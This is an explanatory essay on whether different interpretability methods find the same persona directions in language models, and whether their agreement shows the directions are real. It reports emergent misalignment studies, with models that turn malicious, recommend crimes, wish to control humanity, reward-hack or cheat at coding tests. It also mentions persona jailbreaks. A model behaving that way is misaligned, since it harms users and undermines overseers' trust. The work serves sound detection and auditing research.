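# Do different methods find the same persona directions in language models, and would agreement show that they are real?

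## Persona directions and why their agreement matters

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers associate with a character the model can speak as, or with one of that character's traits. The character might be malicious, a flatterer, or the polite assistant that answers by default. Researchers use these directions to track which character the model is speaking as, and to push its text toward or away from particular characters. They have several methods for finding these directions, and different methods may find different directions.

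A language model learns to simulate characters when it is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of how the speaker talks and what the speaker wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these simulated speakers personas. After this first stage, a model will already act as a crude assistant if it has to fill in the Assistant's lines in a transcript between a user and an "Assistant". Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make those lines helpful and harmless. On this account, the assistant that people talk to is still one of many characters the model can produce, although Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

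### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer works with a list of numbers called an activation. Most research on personas takes activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. An activation has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a response gives one point for the whole response.

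A direction in this space is an arrow, with its length set to one for convenience. The working assumption is that some concepts correspond to arrows, so the further an activation lies along the arrow for flattery, the more flattering the text. The projection measures how far along the arrow an activation lies. It is calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the activation for some response is (5, 10). One method proposes direction A = (1, 0), and another proposes B = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto A is 5 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 5, and the projection onto B is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Neither number means much without something to compare it with, such as the usual range for the model's default assistant.

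*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its axis is the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. The researchers had other AI systems play the user in conversations with three open models, 100 conversations for each of four subjects, and projected the responses onto the axis. The projections stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing help, but drifted toward the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. The further a model was from the assistant end after one turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But a projection is a single number, so it leaves out any differences at right angles to the axis. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were at similar distances from the assistant, even though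 the demon gave more harmful answers.

Researchers compare two arrows using cosine similarity. For arrows of length one, this is the same multiply-and-add; for longer ones, they divide the result by both lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. For A and B, it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.843 between directions for "outgoing" and "solitary", so these traits with opposite names also have nearly opposite directions.

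Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, more than half of all randomly drawn pairs of lines have a cosine of at least 0.6, but in thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for one behavior twice, on separate halves of its test items, and the two fits had a cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a random control direction. A cosine of 0.6 between two persona directions would therefore be far beyond chance, but the directions would still differ considerably. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and 0.6 squared is only 0.36.

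### Steering and ablation

A projection only measures the activation. To test whether a direction affects what a model writes, researchers change the activation while the model is writing.

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction v to its activation h, which becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Lambert describes how steering with a direction for "evil" makes a model's advice slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5, leads it to include manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content at 2.5. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, play an economist and asked it where it came from. Without steering, it named the laboratory that had developed it, but when steered away from its assistant character, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

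Ablation instead removes only the part of the activation h that lies along the direction v, replacing h with h − (h · v)v. This tests whether a behavior depends on the direction, whereas steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behavior.

The ablation experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* shows why a control matters. The researchers studied a kind of derailed response in a model with 80 layers. They removed the direction at every layer, because later layers can rebuild a component that is missing from only one. Afterward, 9 derailed responses remained in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other, so the direction accounted for most of the behavior. Removing a random direction instead changed the wording of 42 out of 50 responses in one half and 44 out of 50 in the other, but the derailing continued, so changed wording alone is weak evidence that an intervention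 has affected anything important.

In the toy example, ablating A turns (5, 10) into (0, 10) and lowers the projection onto B from 11 to 8. Steering by 2 along A raises the projection onto B by 1.2. Changing an activation along one direction also changes its projection onto any direction that overlaps with it, so a successful steering experiment does not by itself show that researchers have found the right direction rather than a nearby one.

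### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence about persona directions comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specific dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that had security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment.

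Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that code was not essential. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The test used 44 prompts and was fairly strict, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

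The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, where the model gets no bad examples to copy, only a score for each answer it produces. Because a score carries very little information, they took this as a hint that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it. Other groups have since reported other causes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites cases that arose from reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task as intended, including one in a developer's production training. Training on insecure code now produces misalignment reliably enough that the experiments in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* use it to create a misaligned GPT-4.1 for another purpose.

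Marks and colleagues use personas to explain why training a model on insecure code can lead it to threaten humanity. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious than to be a competent and ethical assistant. In their account, training on such code makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write it, including in that person's other behavior. If this is right, the effect should vanish when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because supplying it is then ordinary helpfulness, and it does. More direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models trained on bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

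If this explanation is right, something inside the model should correspond to the malicious character and be more active after the bad training than before. Researchers can look for it by comparing the emergently misaligned model with the same model before that training.

### Three senses of "real"

Researchers use three methods to find persona directions. The first uses contrasting prompts and subtracts the model's average activation when a persona is absent from its average when the persona is present. The result is called a contrastive direction. The second method trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has its own direction, and researchers look for latents that correspond to a character. The third method has the model play many roles and computes the principal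 components of the resulting activations, which are the axes along which they vary most.

Persona directions matter to monitoring, auditing and philosophy, so it is important to know whether agreement between these methods is evidence that the directions are real. Lambert describes monitoring a model by projecting the last token of a prompt onto a persona direction, which predicts how strongly a trait will show in the response before the model starts writing it. Marks and colleagues expect audits of future systems to be able to rely on internal representations of traits such as deception, but concede that current tools may mostly find the representations that are easiest to read. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies persona vectors to the philosophical problem of how to individuate minds in a language model. Each of these uses requires the direction to be real, but not all in the same sense.

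In its weakest sense, "real" means that a direction is *independent of method*, not an artifact of the one procedure that produced it. Agreement between methods bears most directly on this sense. Lu and colleagues compared their contrastive Assistant Axis with the first principal component of their role-play activations. The cosine was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models and above 0.71 at the middle layers, where at least half of each direction's squared length lies along the other. Methods can still agree on a direction that the model does not use to produce the character. If playful characters happened to write shorter sentences than sober ones, for example, every method might recover a direction for sentence length.

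A stronger claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that its own computation depends on it, and testing this requires interventions. Wang and colleagues started with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after bad fine-tuning, and steered with each of them. Ten stood out, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also picks out plausible candidates first, in four open models, and then steers with them to see which have an effect. However, strong steering might produce a behavior through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Ablation comes closer to testing the claim because it shows what the model can still do without the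 direction. A model may also use more than any single direction can represent, and Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single linear direction "likely flawed".

The third claim is that the direction is *specific to a character*, and does not merely track a tone of voice or a topic. Ordinary extraction prompts make this hard to judge. *Steering at the Source* (2026) obtained a "humorous" persona vector by contrasting instructions to use jokes, puns and a witty tone with instructions to stay neutral and professional. The resulting direction surely represents wit, but much less obviously a character. The same doubt applies to the ten latents of Wang and colleagues. They interpret the strongest one as a character because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that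 assign the model a persona. The other latents include ones for satire, understatement and scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues call three of the sarcasm-related latents "sarcastic personas", though one could as easily say they track a tone of voice.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures the overlap between sets of eight directions for persona, style and topic, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Persona overlapped with style at 0.182 and with topic at 0.097, while random directions would overlap at about 0.0016. In that experiment, about 82 percent of the persona set therefore lay outside the style set, but the overlap between the two was still over a hundred times what chance would produce.

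## How the three methods find a persona direction

The three methods differ in what researchers decide in advance. To find a contrastive direction, they choose a trait and write instructions for it before examining the model's activations. To find a latent, they train a sparse autoencoder first and then search its latents for characters. With principal components, they choose a set of roles but don't specify how the roles differ.

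### Contrasting prompts

Chen and colleagues devised the usual pipeline for contrastive directions in 2025, and later studies have reused it with small changes. It starts with a written description of a trait. *Steering at the Source* defines evil as harming and manipulating people out of malice and hatred, and describes a "loser" persona as someone who feels chronically unsuccessful and gives up easily. The traits can be specialized. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists 17 for clinicians, including empathy, premature reassurance and over-pathologizing.

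Another language model then turns the description into experimental materials. Lu and colleagues, who ran this pipeline on 240 traits alongside their work on roles, published the template they used. In it, they request five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins), 40 questions, and a scoring prompt for a judge. In the sample pair for "impolite", one instruction is to respond harshly and the other is to respond politely and respectfully. The questions must give the model a chance to show the trait without openly asking for it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who finds a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An evil response is to keep the money and return the wallet empty.

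The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked 20 questions under each of five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses per persona. *Neural Transparency* (2025) collected 400 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

A model instructed to be evil may refuse or give decent advice, so another language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept only responses that scored at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* kept responses to the positive instructions that scored above 50 for the trait, and responses to the negative instructions that scored below 50.

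For each response that survives, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the response tokens. They then average over the responses in each set and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ is the mean activation when the trait is present, m₋ is the mean when it is absent, and v is the contrastive direction. In two dimensions, if m₊ is (4, 7) and m₋ is (1, 3), then v is (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which is direction B in the toy example above.

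Using the same questions for both sets of responses matters because the subtraction removes whatever the sets have in common. Suppose every question is about money, and talk of money adds 10 to the first entry of every activation. The two means become (14, 7) and (11, 3), but their difference is still (3, 4). Anything that differs between the sets remains in the result, whether or not it belongs to the trait.

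Researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. *Persona Matters* computed three versions, from the mean over the prompt, the mean over the response and the last token of the prompt, and used the response version in its experiments. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its prompts for extraversion tell the model to be outgoing and energetic or reserved and introspective. A direction taken from the last prompt token reflects how the model processes an instruction. A response mean also reflects the words the model writes, so it is closer to the model's behavior but picks up more of its writing style.

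The negative side of the contrast can be the default assistant instead of the opposite trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses existing directions for whole roles, each calculated by subtracting the default assistant's activation from the model's activation in that role. These directions reduced sycophancy about as well as a direction built specifically to control it.

Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) compared vectors made with prompts from several models, applying them all to LLaMA-3-8B. Prompts from larger models gave slightly better results on a personality benchmark, and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking gave the best score, 9.60. But the benchmark measures the steered model's behavior, so vectors with similar scores may still point in different directions.

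Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method alone to study when persona directions appear during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. A model at this stage cannot follow system prompts, so they instead described a character named Alex and asked what Alex would do. They also scaled each steering vector to a fraction of the model's typical activation length, which changes a good deal over training.

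Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the pipeline can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The steering effect for evil had leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions for the same traits at the end of pretraining. At that similarity, only about 9 percent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. So the contrastive method can find a direction that steers toward a trait, but other directions may steer toward it too.

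### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, a sparsity constraint and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a score for every latent in the dictionary. The sparsity constraint sets nearly all the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, called its decoder vector, and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues used a design called TopK, which keeps only the k highest scores for each token:

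z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

W is the encoder's weight matrix, b is an offset that is the same for every activation, z₁ to zₙ are the scores, most of which are zero, and d₁ to dₙ are the decoder vectors. Training adjusts W, b and the decoder vectors to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the offset is zero and each latent's score is the projection of the activation onto its decoder vector, the activation (5, 10) from the toy example gives scores of 5, 10 and 11. If k is 1, only the third latent stays active, and the decoder outputs 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8). The first entry is 1.6 too high and the second is 1.2 too low. Training over billions of tokens rotates the decoder vectors to reduce these kinds of errors.

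Each token can use only a few latents, so the dictionary works best when each latent stands for something that recurs in text. This is why people can often interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active. A character will get its own latent only if that helps to reconstruct activations, because the training objective has no term for characters.

Wang and colleagues allowed 64 of their 2.1 million latents to be active for each token, or about one in 33,000. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, as it processed 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose this text because they expected the representations that matter most for generalization to form during pretraining. They also added a term to the training objective to deal with latents that had stayed inactive for 10 million tokens,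 since a large dictionary otherwise tends to accumulate latents that never activate.

### From two million latents to ten

To narrow down this dictionary, Wang and colleagues used a procedure they called model diffing. They ran GPT-4o on their 44 misalignment prompts before and after bad fine-tuning, using the same autoencoder both times. They averaged each latent's activity over all tokens except the system message, then subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it.

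They did this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by their average rise. Each latent's number is its place in this ranking, so the toxic persona latent, #10, had the tenth-largest rise.

In the first round of steering, they tried the top 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the second round, they tested the 40 latents that had produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each of these latents, they picked the highest strength at which at most 10 percent of responses were incoherent, then compared the latents at those strengths to choose the final ten.

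The rise in activity was only a rough guide. None of the nine latents whose activity rose more than #10's made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. A latent can become more active after bad fine-tuning without doing much to cause bad behavior, so selection depended mostly on the steering test.

Researchers looking for an unknown problem would not have test prompts that bring it out, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. The most important candidates would therefore have been found without such prompts, but the steering step still depended on knowing which behavior to look for.

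### What the latents do

Wang and colleagues measured how closely latent #10 tracks jailbreaks that use a persona. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts, had a model pick out those that describe a rule-breaking persona for the assistant to adopt, and compared these with other jailbreaks and with ordinary requests. In random pairs, the latent is more active on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary request about 96 percent of the time, and more active than on another kind of jailbreak 93 percent of the time. The second comparison is more informative because all the prompts in it are written to get around the model's safeguards, but only some use a persona.

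Steering gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues amplified latent #10 and offered GPT-4o one wish, its answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people. They describe the style as that of a comically evil character. But when they compared the latent's decoder vector with the directions that make the model write particular words, the closest matches included "killing", "attackers" and "executions", which fit violent subject matter just as well as a violent character.

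Of the three main sarcasm latents, #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on reports of someone else being sarcastic, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat transcripts, all three are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic, or in the reply that follows.

The other nine latents could also both raise and lower misalignment, but the ten did not all produce the same misbehavior. The toxic persona latent led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas #31 could make it state falsehoods. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to raise #31 and #55, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice raised #249, the latent for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern any single latent produced, so the toxic persona is the strongest part of the explanation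 but not all of it.

Wang and colleagues also asked why training on bad advice raises latent #10. They steered the original GPT-4o toward the latent and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on nearly every set of correct advice. Raising this latent is therefore one way for a model to do better at the narrow task, but it also brings out the persona's other traits.

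The latent can also be used to detect misaligned models. Among the fine-tuned models in the main comparison, the rise in #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and the best latents could classify models accurately from a single test prompt. This result is partly due to selection, since the researchers had ranked the latents by their rise in nine of the misaligned models, but that ranking did not guarantee that the rises would be smaller in the aligned models.

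Two other experiments are better evidence because they involved models that were not used in the ranking. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the misalignment score stayed at zero, but latent #10 was already more active. Latent #10 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at coding tests, which also scored zero but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

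The detector can miss misaligned behavior. Models fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave misaligned answers while latent #10 stayed fairly inactive. These models had usually also become somewhat incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. If they are right, normal activity in this latent rules out emergent misalignment but not other causes of bad behavior.

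### Taking principal components of many roles

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs many different characters. Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, ranging from gamers and consultants to ghosts and hive minds. The same model wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers paired each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from the default assistant, using the same questions with either a neutral system prompt or none.

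A judge then labeled the responses as full or partial role-play. For example, a model told to play a robot was fully role-playing if it spoke as the robot and never mentioned being an AI system, and partially role-playing if it took on some robotic traits but still identified itself as an AI assistant. The researchers discarded responses in which the model refused or ignored the role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the response tokens separately for full and partial role-play, as long as there were at least ten responses of that kind. One role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This left 448 role vectors for Google's Gemma 2 27B, 463 for Qwen 3 32B and 377 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

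Before looking for components, the researchers centered the vectors by subtracting the average role vector r̄ from each role vector rᵢ. Otherwise, the first component would mostly point toward whatever all the role-play responses have in common. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction u of length one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/n) × the sum over all n roles of [u · (rᵢ − r̄)]²

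This is the variance of the projections onto u, which measures how far the roles spread out along u. The second component, PC2, has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

For example, suppose four role vectors lie at (4, 3), (−4, −3), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) after centering. Their projections along the direction (0.8, 0.6) are 5, −5, 0 and 0, whose squares sum to 50. Their projections along the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8) are 0, 0, 1 and −1, whose squares sum to 2. The first direction is PC1, and it explains 50/52, or about 96 percent, of the variance. Reversing it to (−0.8, −0.6) gives the same variance, so PCA does not determine which end is positive.

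Lu and colleagues needed only 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The roles therefore differ from one another in few ways compared with the thousands of dimensions that activations have.

But this is variance among role averages, and averaging up to 1,200 responses removes most of the variation between individual answers. Across 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, the components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance. The researchers suggest that the rest relates to the responses' content and syntax.

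### What lies along the components

PCA does not label its components, so Lu and colleagues interpreted each one by looking at which roles had the highest and lowest cosine similarity with it. In Llama, one end of PC1 has the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard, and the other has the interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The two lists differ in several ways at once. The roles in the first are more fantastical and theatrical, while those in the second do careful work for someone else. Lu and colleagues read PC1 as a measure of how closely a character resembles the assistant.

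They checked this by projecting the default assistant's average activation onto the components. They scaled each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1, then measured the assistant's distance from the nearer end. On PC1 the distance was 0.03, so the assistant was almost as extreme as the role at that end. On each of the next nine components, the distance was between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the midpoint.

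This is good evidence for their reading, because the calculation of PC1 was not designed to separate the assistant from the other characters. But the result depends on which characters were included. The list had many helpful professionals and many ghosts and monsters, and PCA finds the largest differences among the characters it is given. If the list had included only professionals, PC1 might well have been something else.

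The later components are harder to name. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to very individual humans, such as a teenager or a procrastinator. Qwen's PC3 has caregivers, counselors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. Lu and colleagues labeled it empathetic to blunt, with a question mark, but the same ten roles could also fit the label of trustworthiness.

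They also ran PCA on directions for 240 traits, extracted with the contrastive pipeline. Again, a few components explained 70 percent of the variance, four in Gemma and Qwen and seven in Llama. PC1 separated traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm from traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The assistant-like end of the axis therefore appears even when the directions come from traits instead of characters such as ghosts and leviathans. However, a language model still wrote the instructions, and it may associate good traits with each other and bad traits with each other.

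Lu and colleagues recommend the contrastive version of the Assistant Axis over PC1 for work on other models. The contrastive version is defined as the difference between the assistant and other roles, whereas PC1 captures the largest source of variation, which might be something else in another model. In all three methods, the more researchers specify in advance, the surer they can be of what a direction is meant to represent, but the less they learn from finding it.

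| Method | What researchers supply | What the computation finds | How the direction gets its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction | A trait, opposed instructions, shared questions and a judge's scoring rules | The difference between the average activations of the two sets of responses | Researchers choose the name before they start |
| Sparse autoencoder with model diffing | Training text, the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents; then models before and after fine-tuning, and a test for the behavior | A dictionary of unlabeled directions, the latents that rise most after fine-tuning, and their effects when steered | Researchers read the passages where a latent is most active and examine the steered responses |
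| Principal components | A cast of roles, instructions for playing them, shared questions and a judge's scoring rules | The axes along which the roles vary most, in order, with no labels and no positive end | Researchers look at the roles at each end |

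## The case that agreement shows something real

The three methods depend on different choices, so a mistake in one need not carry over to the others. For example, a badly worded instruction can skew a contrastive direction, but it has no effect on a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. If the methods still find the same direction, the simplest explanation seems to be that they are detecting something real in the model. Scientists have reasoned this way about atoms and cells, and philosophers of science have tried to work out when the reasoning holds.

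### Several routes to one result

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gave the idea its standard form. Wimsatt calls a thing robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it, and he uses robustness to tell real things from artifacts. An ordinary table is robust in this sense. Its edges are in the same place whether someone looks at them or runs a hand along them, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

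The argument depends on how errors combine. A chain of m reasoning steps, each with probability p of going wrong, succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, because every step must succeed. With ten steps and a 5 percent chance of error at each, that is only about 60 percent. Adding separate routes to the same conclusion instead reduces the risk of error, because m routes that each fail with probability p all fail together with probability pᵐ. If three routes each fail 30 percent of the time, all three fail only 2.7 percent of the time. Several mediocre methods can do better together than one good method, as long as their errors are independent.

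Wimsatt built this condition into a four-step procedure. Researchers collect independent ways of studying a thing, look for what stays the same across them, establish how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails. If they wrongly assume that the methods are independent, the result only appears robust and the multiplication above does not apply.

Real things can also fail the test. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which averaged out random noise and made fixed features clearer. The procedure also removed the moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program to restore it. A character that a model plays only in certain contexts could similarly disappear from a direction averaged over hundreds of responses. Disagreement between methods is therefore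 weaker evidence against a persona than agreement is for one.

A result can also become hard to give up because a great deal of other work depends on it, even without independent evidence for it. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, call this entrenchment and distinguish it from robustness. The contrastive pipeline of Chen and colleagues is becoming entrenched because so many later studies have reused it. Those studies also inherit the pipeline's errors, so their number does not make the directions they find robust.

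### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The standard example of robustness is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work in the early twentieth century. Perrin wanted to measure Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of any substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. N is about 6 × 10²³. Nobody could count molecules directly, and scientists had argued for decades about whether physics and chemistry should rely on them.

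The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, describes several of the routes to N. One uses electrolysis, in which an electric current splits a dissolved substance into its parts. Splitting a standard quantity of hydrochloric acid always takes the same charge, F, which is about 96,500 coulombs. If the acid consists of N molecules, and each splits into ions carrying the smallest possible charge, e, then:

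Ne = F

The charge e is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and dividing F by e gives an N of about 6 × 10²³.

Perrin's own route used Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. He assumed that a visible grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and that the grains spread out vertically in the liquid like the molecules of a gas. The grains thin out with height, and for grains of known weight, the rate at which they thin out gives their average energy, W. In the kinetic theory of gases, W is related to N by:

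W = 3RT / 2N

Here R is a known constant and T is the temperature, so measuring W gives N. Perrin then tested Einstein's theory of Brownian motion in further experiments and got the same values again. The radioactive decay of radium provided another way to determine N.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that this kind of agreement points to a common cause. If several witnesses tell the same story about an accident without having spoken to one another, the likely explanation is that they all saw it. Similarly, jittering grains do not affect decaying radium, and neither affects a current passing through acid. On Salmon's reading, the measurements agree because matter really consists of molecules, in the number the measurements indicate.

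### Two microscopes

In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes a simpler case from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets. Biologists call the dots dense bodies, which means only that they show up under an electron microscope without staining. They could have been part of the cell, or the microscope could have produced them.

To find out, researchers mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then prepared the slices that showed striking patterns of dots for a fluorescence microscope and photographed them again. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same arrangement. The electron microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope makes a stain glow. Hacking says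 it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

The grid provides a further check because its design is known. A manufacturer draws it large in ink, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. When a dozen kinds of microscope all show the letters that someone drew, users have good reason to trust the microscopes. Persona research has only a rough equivalent. Researchers know what data they used to fine-tune a misaligned model, but they did not choose the direction in which its activations would move, so they cannot check the direction they find against a known answer.

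Hacking does not think agreement between microscopes is conclusive. Dark patches on a hot road can look like puddles from several angles and still be an illusion. Biologists have other reasons to trust what they see. They can interfere with it, for example by injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching what happens, and the structures they see have distinct chemical properties.

The photographs of the platelets match dot for dot, and anyone can see this without knowing much about either microscope. Perrin's measurements, by contrast, can be compared only after a theory converts each of them into a value for N, so their agreement is only as trustworthy as those theories.

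Persona directions resemble both cases. Researchers can compare two directions from the same layer of the same model as directly as two photographs, by calculating their cosine similarity. But the directions' names depend on how researchers worded an instruction or interpreted a set of passages. Two research groups could each find an "evil" direction and discover that the two are nearly perpendicular. They could also find the same direction and call it "evil" in one paper and "sarcastic" in another. The realist argument therefore needs the directions themselves to agree, not just their names.

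### What agreement entitles people to believe

In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen turns Wimsatt's criterion into a rule about belief. Scientists are justified in believing that something is real if they have robust evidence for it, and more robust evidence gives stronger justification. On this view, reality does not come in degrees. Eronen writes that scientists have better grounds for believing in neurons than in the Higgs boson, because they have many more ways of detecting neurons, but that the Higgs boson is no less real.

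One of Eronen's examples resembles the search for personas. In 1969, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick were recording from cells in the retinas of cats when they found some with an unusual response to light, which was slow and tracked its intensity. They positively identified only three among hundreds of cells. They suggested that these "luminance units" signalled to the brain how bright the surroundings were, but thought it risky to call them a distinct type of cell. Decades later, researchers pursuing a different line of work found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and behave in much the same way. Researchers can now identify these cells by staining for the pigment, recording their electrical activity or disabling genes. Eronen thinks they are very likely the cells that Barlow and Levick found. If so, the cells were real in 1969, but scientists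 did not have strong grounds for believing in them until later.

One objection is that scientists have had apparently robust evidence for things that do not exist. Chemists once seemed to have several ways to detect phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning materials. Eronen replies that these methods shared unsupported theoretical assumptions or had other flaws, so the evidence was never robust. On this view, the rule still holds but is harder to use, because the chemists did not know which of their shared assumptions were wrong, and people who study personas may not know which of theirs are wrong either.

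Van Fraassen's deeper objection is that philosophers have misunderstood what Perrin achieved. He argues that a theory is properly empirical only if each of its important quantities can be measured and different measurements give the same value. Perrin's work met both requirements for N. But every measurement of N assumes part of the theory. The electrolysis measurement, for instance, assumes that ions carry fixed charges, and the Brownian one assumes that visible grains behave like molecules. In his view, the agreement shows that the theory is consistent with itself and with the experiments, which is a considerable success but does not prove that molecules exist.

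He points out that Perrin treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres, although research at the time had already shown that this could not be entirely right. Perrin also explained how to do without molecules. Setting two formulas for N equal eliminates N and leaves a relation between things that people can measure, such as the decay of radium and the movement of grains.

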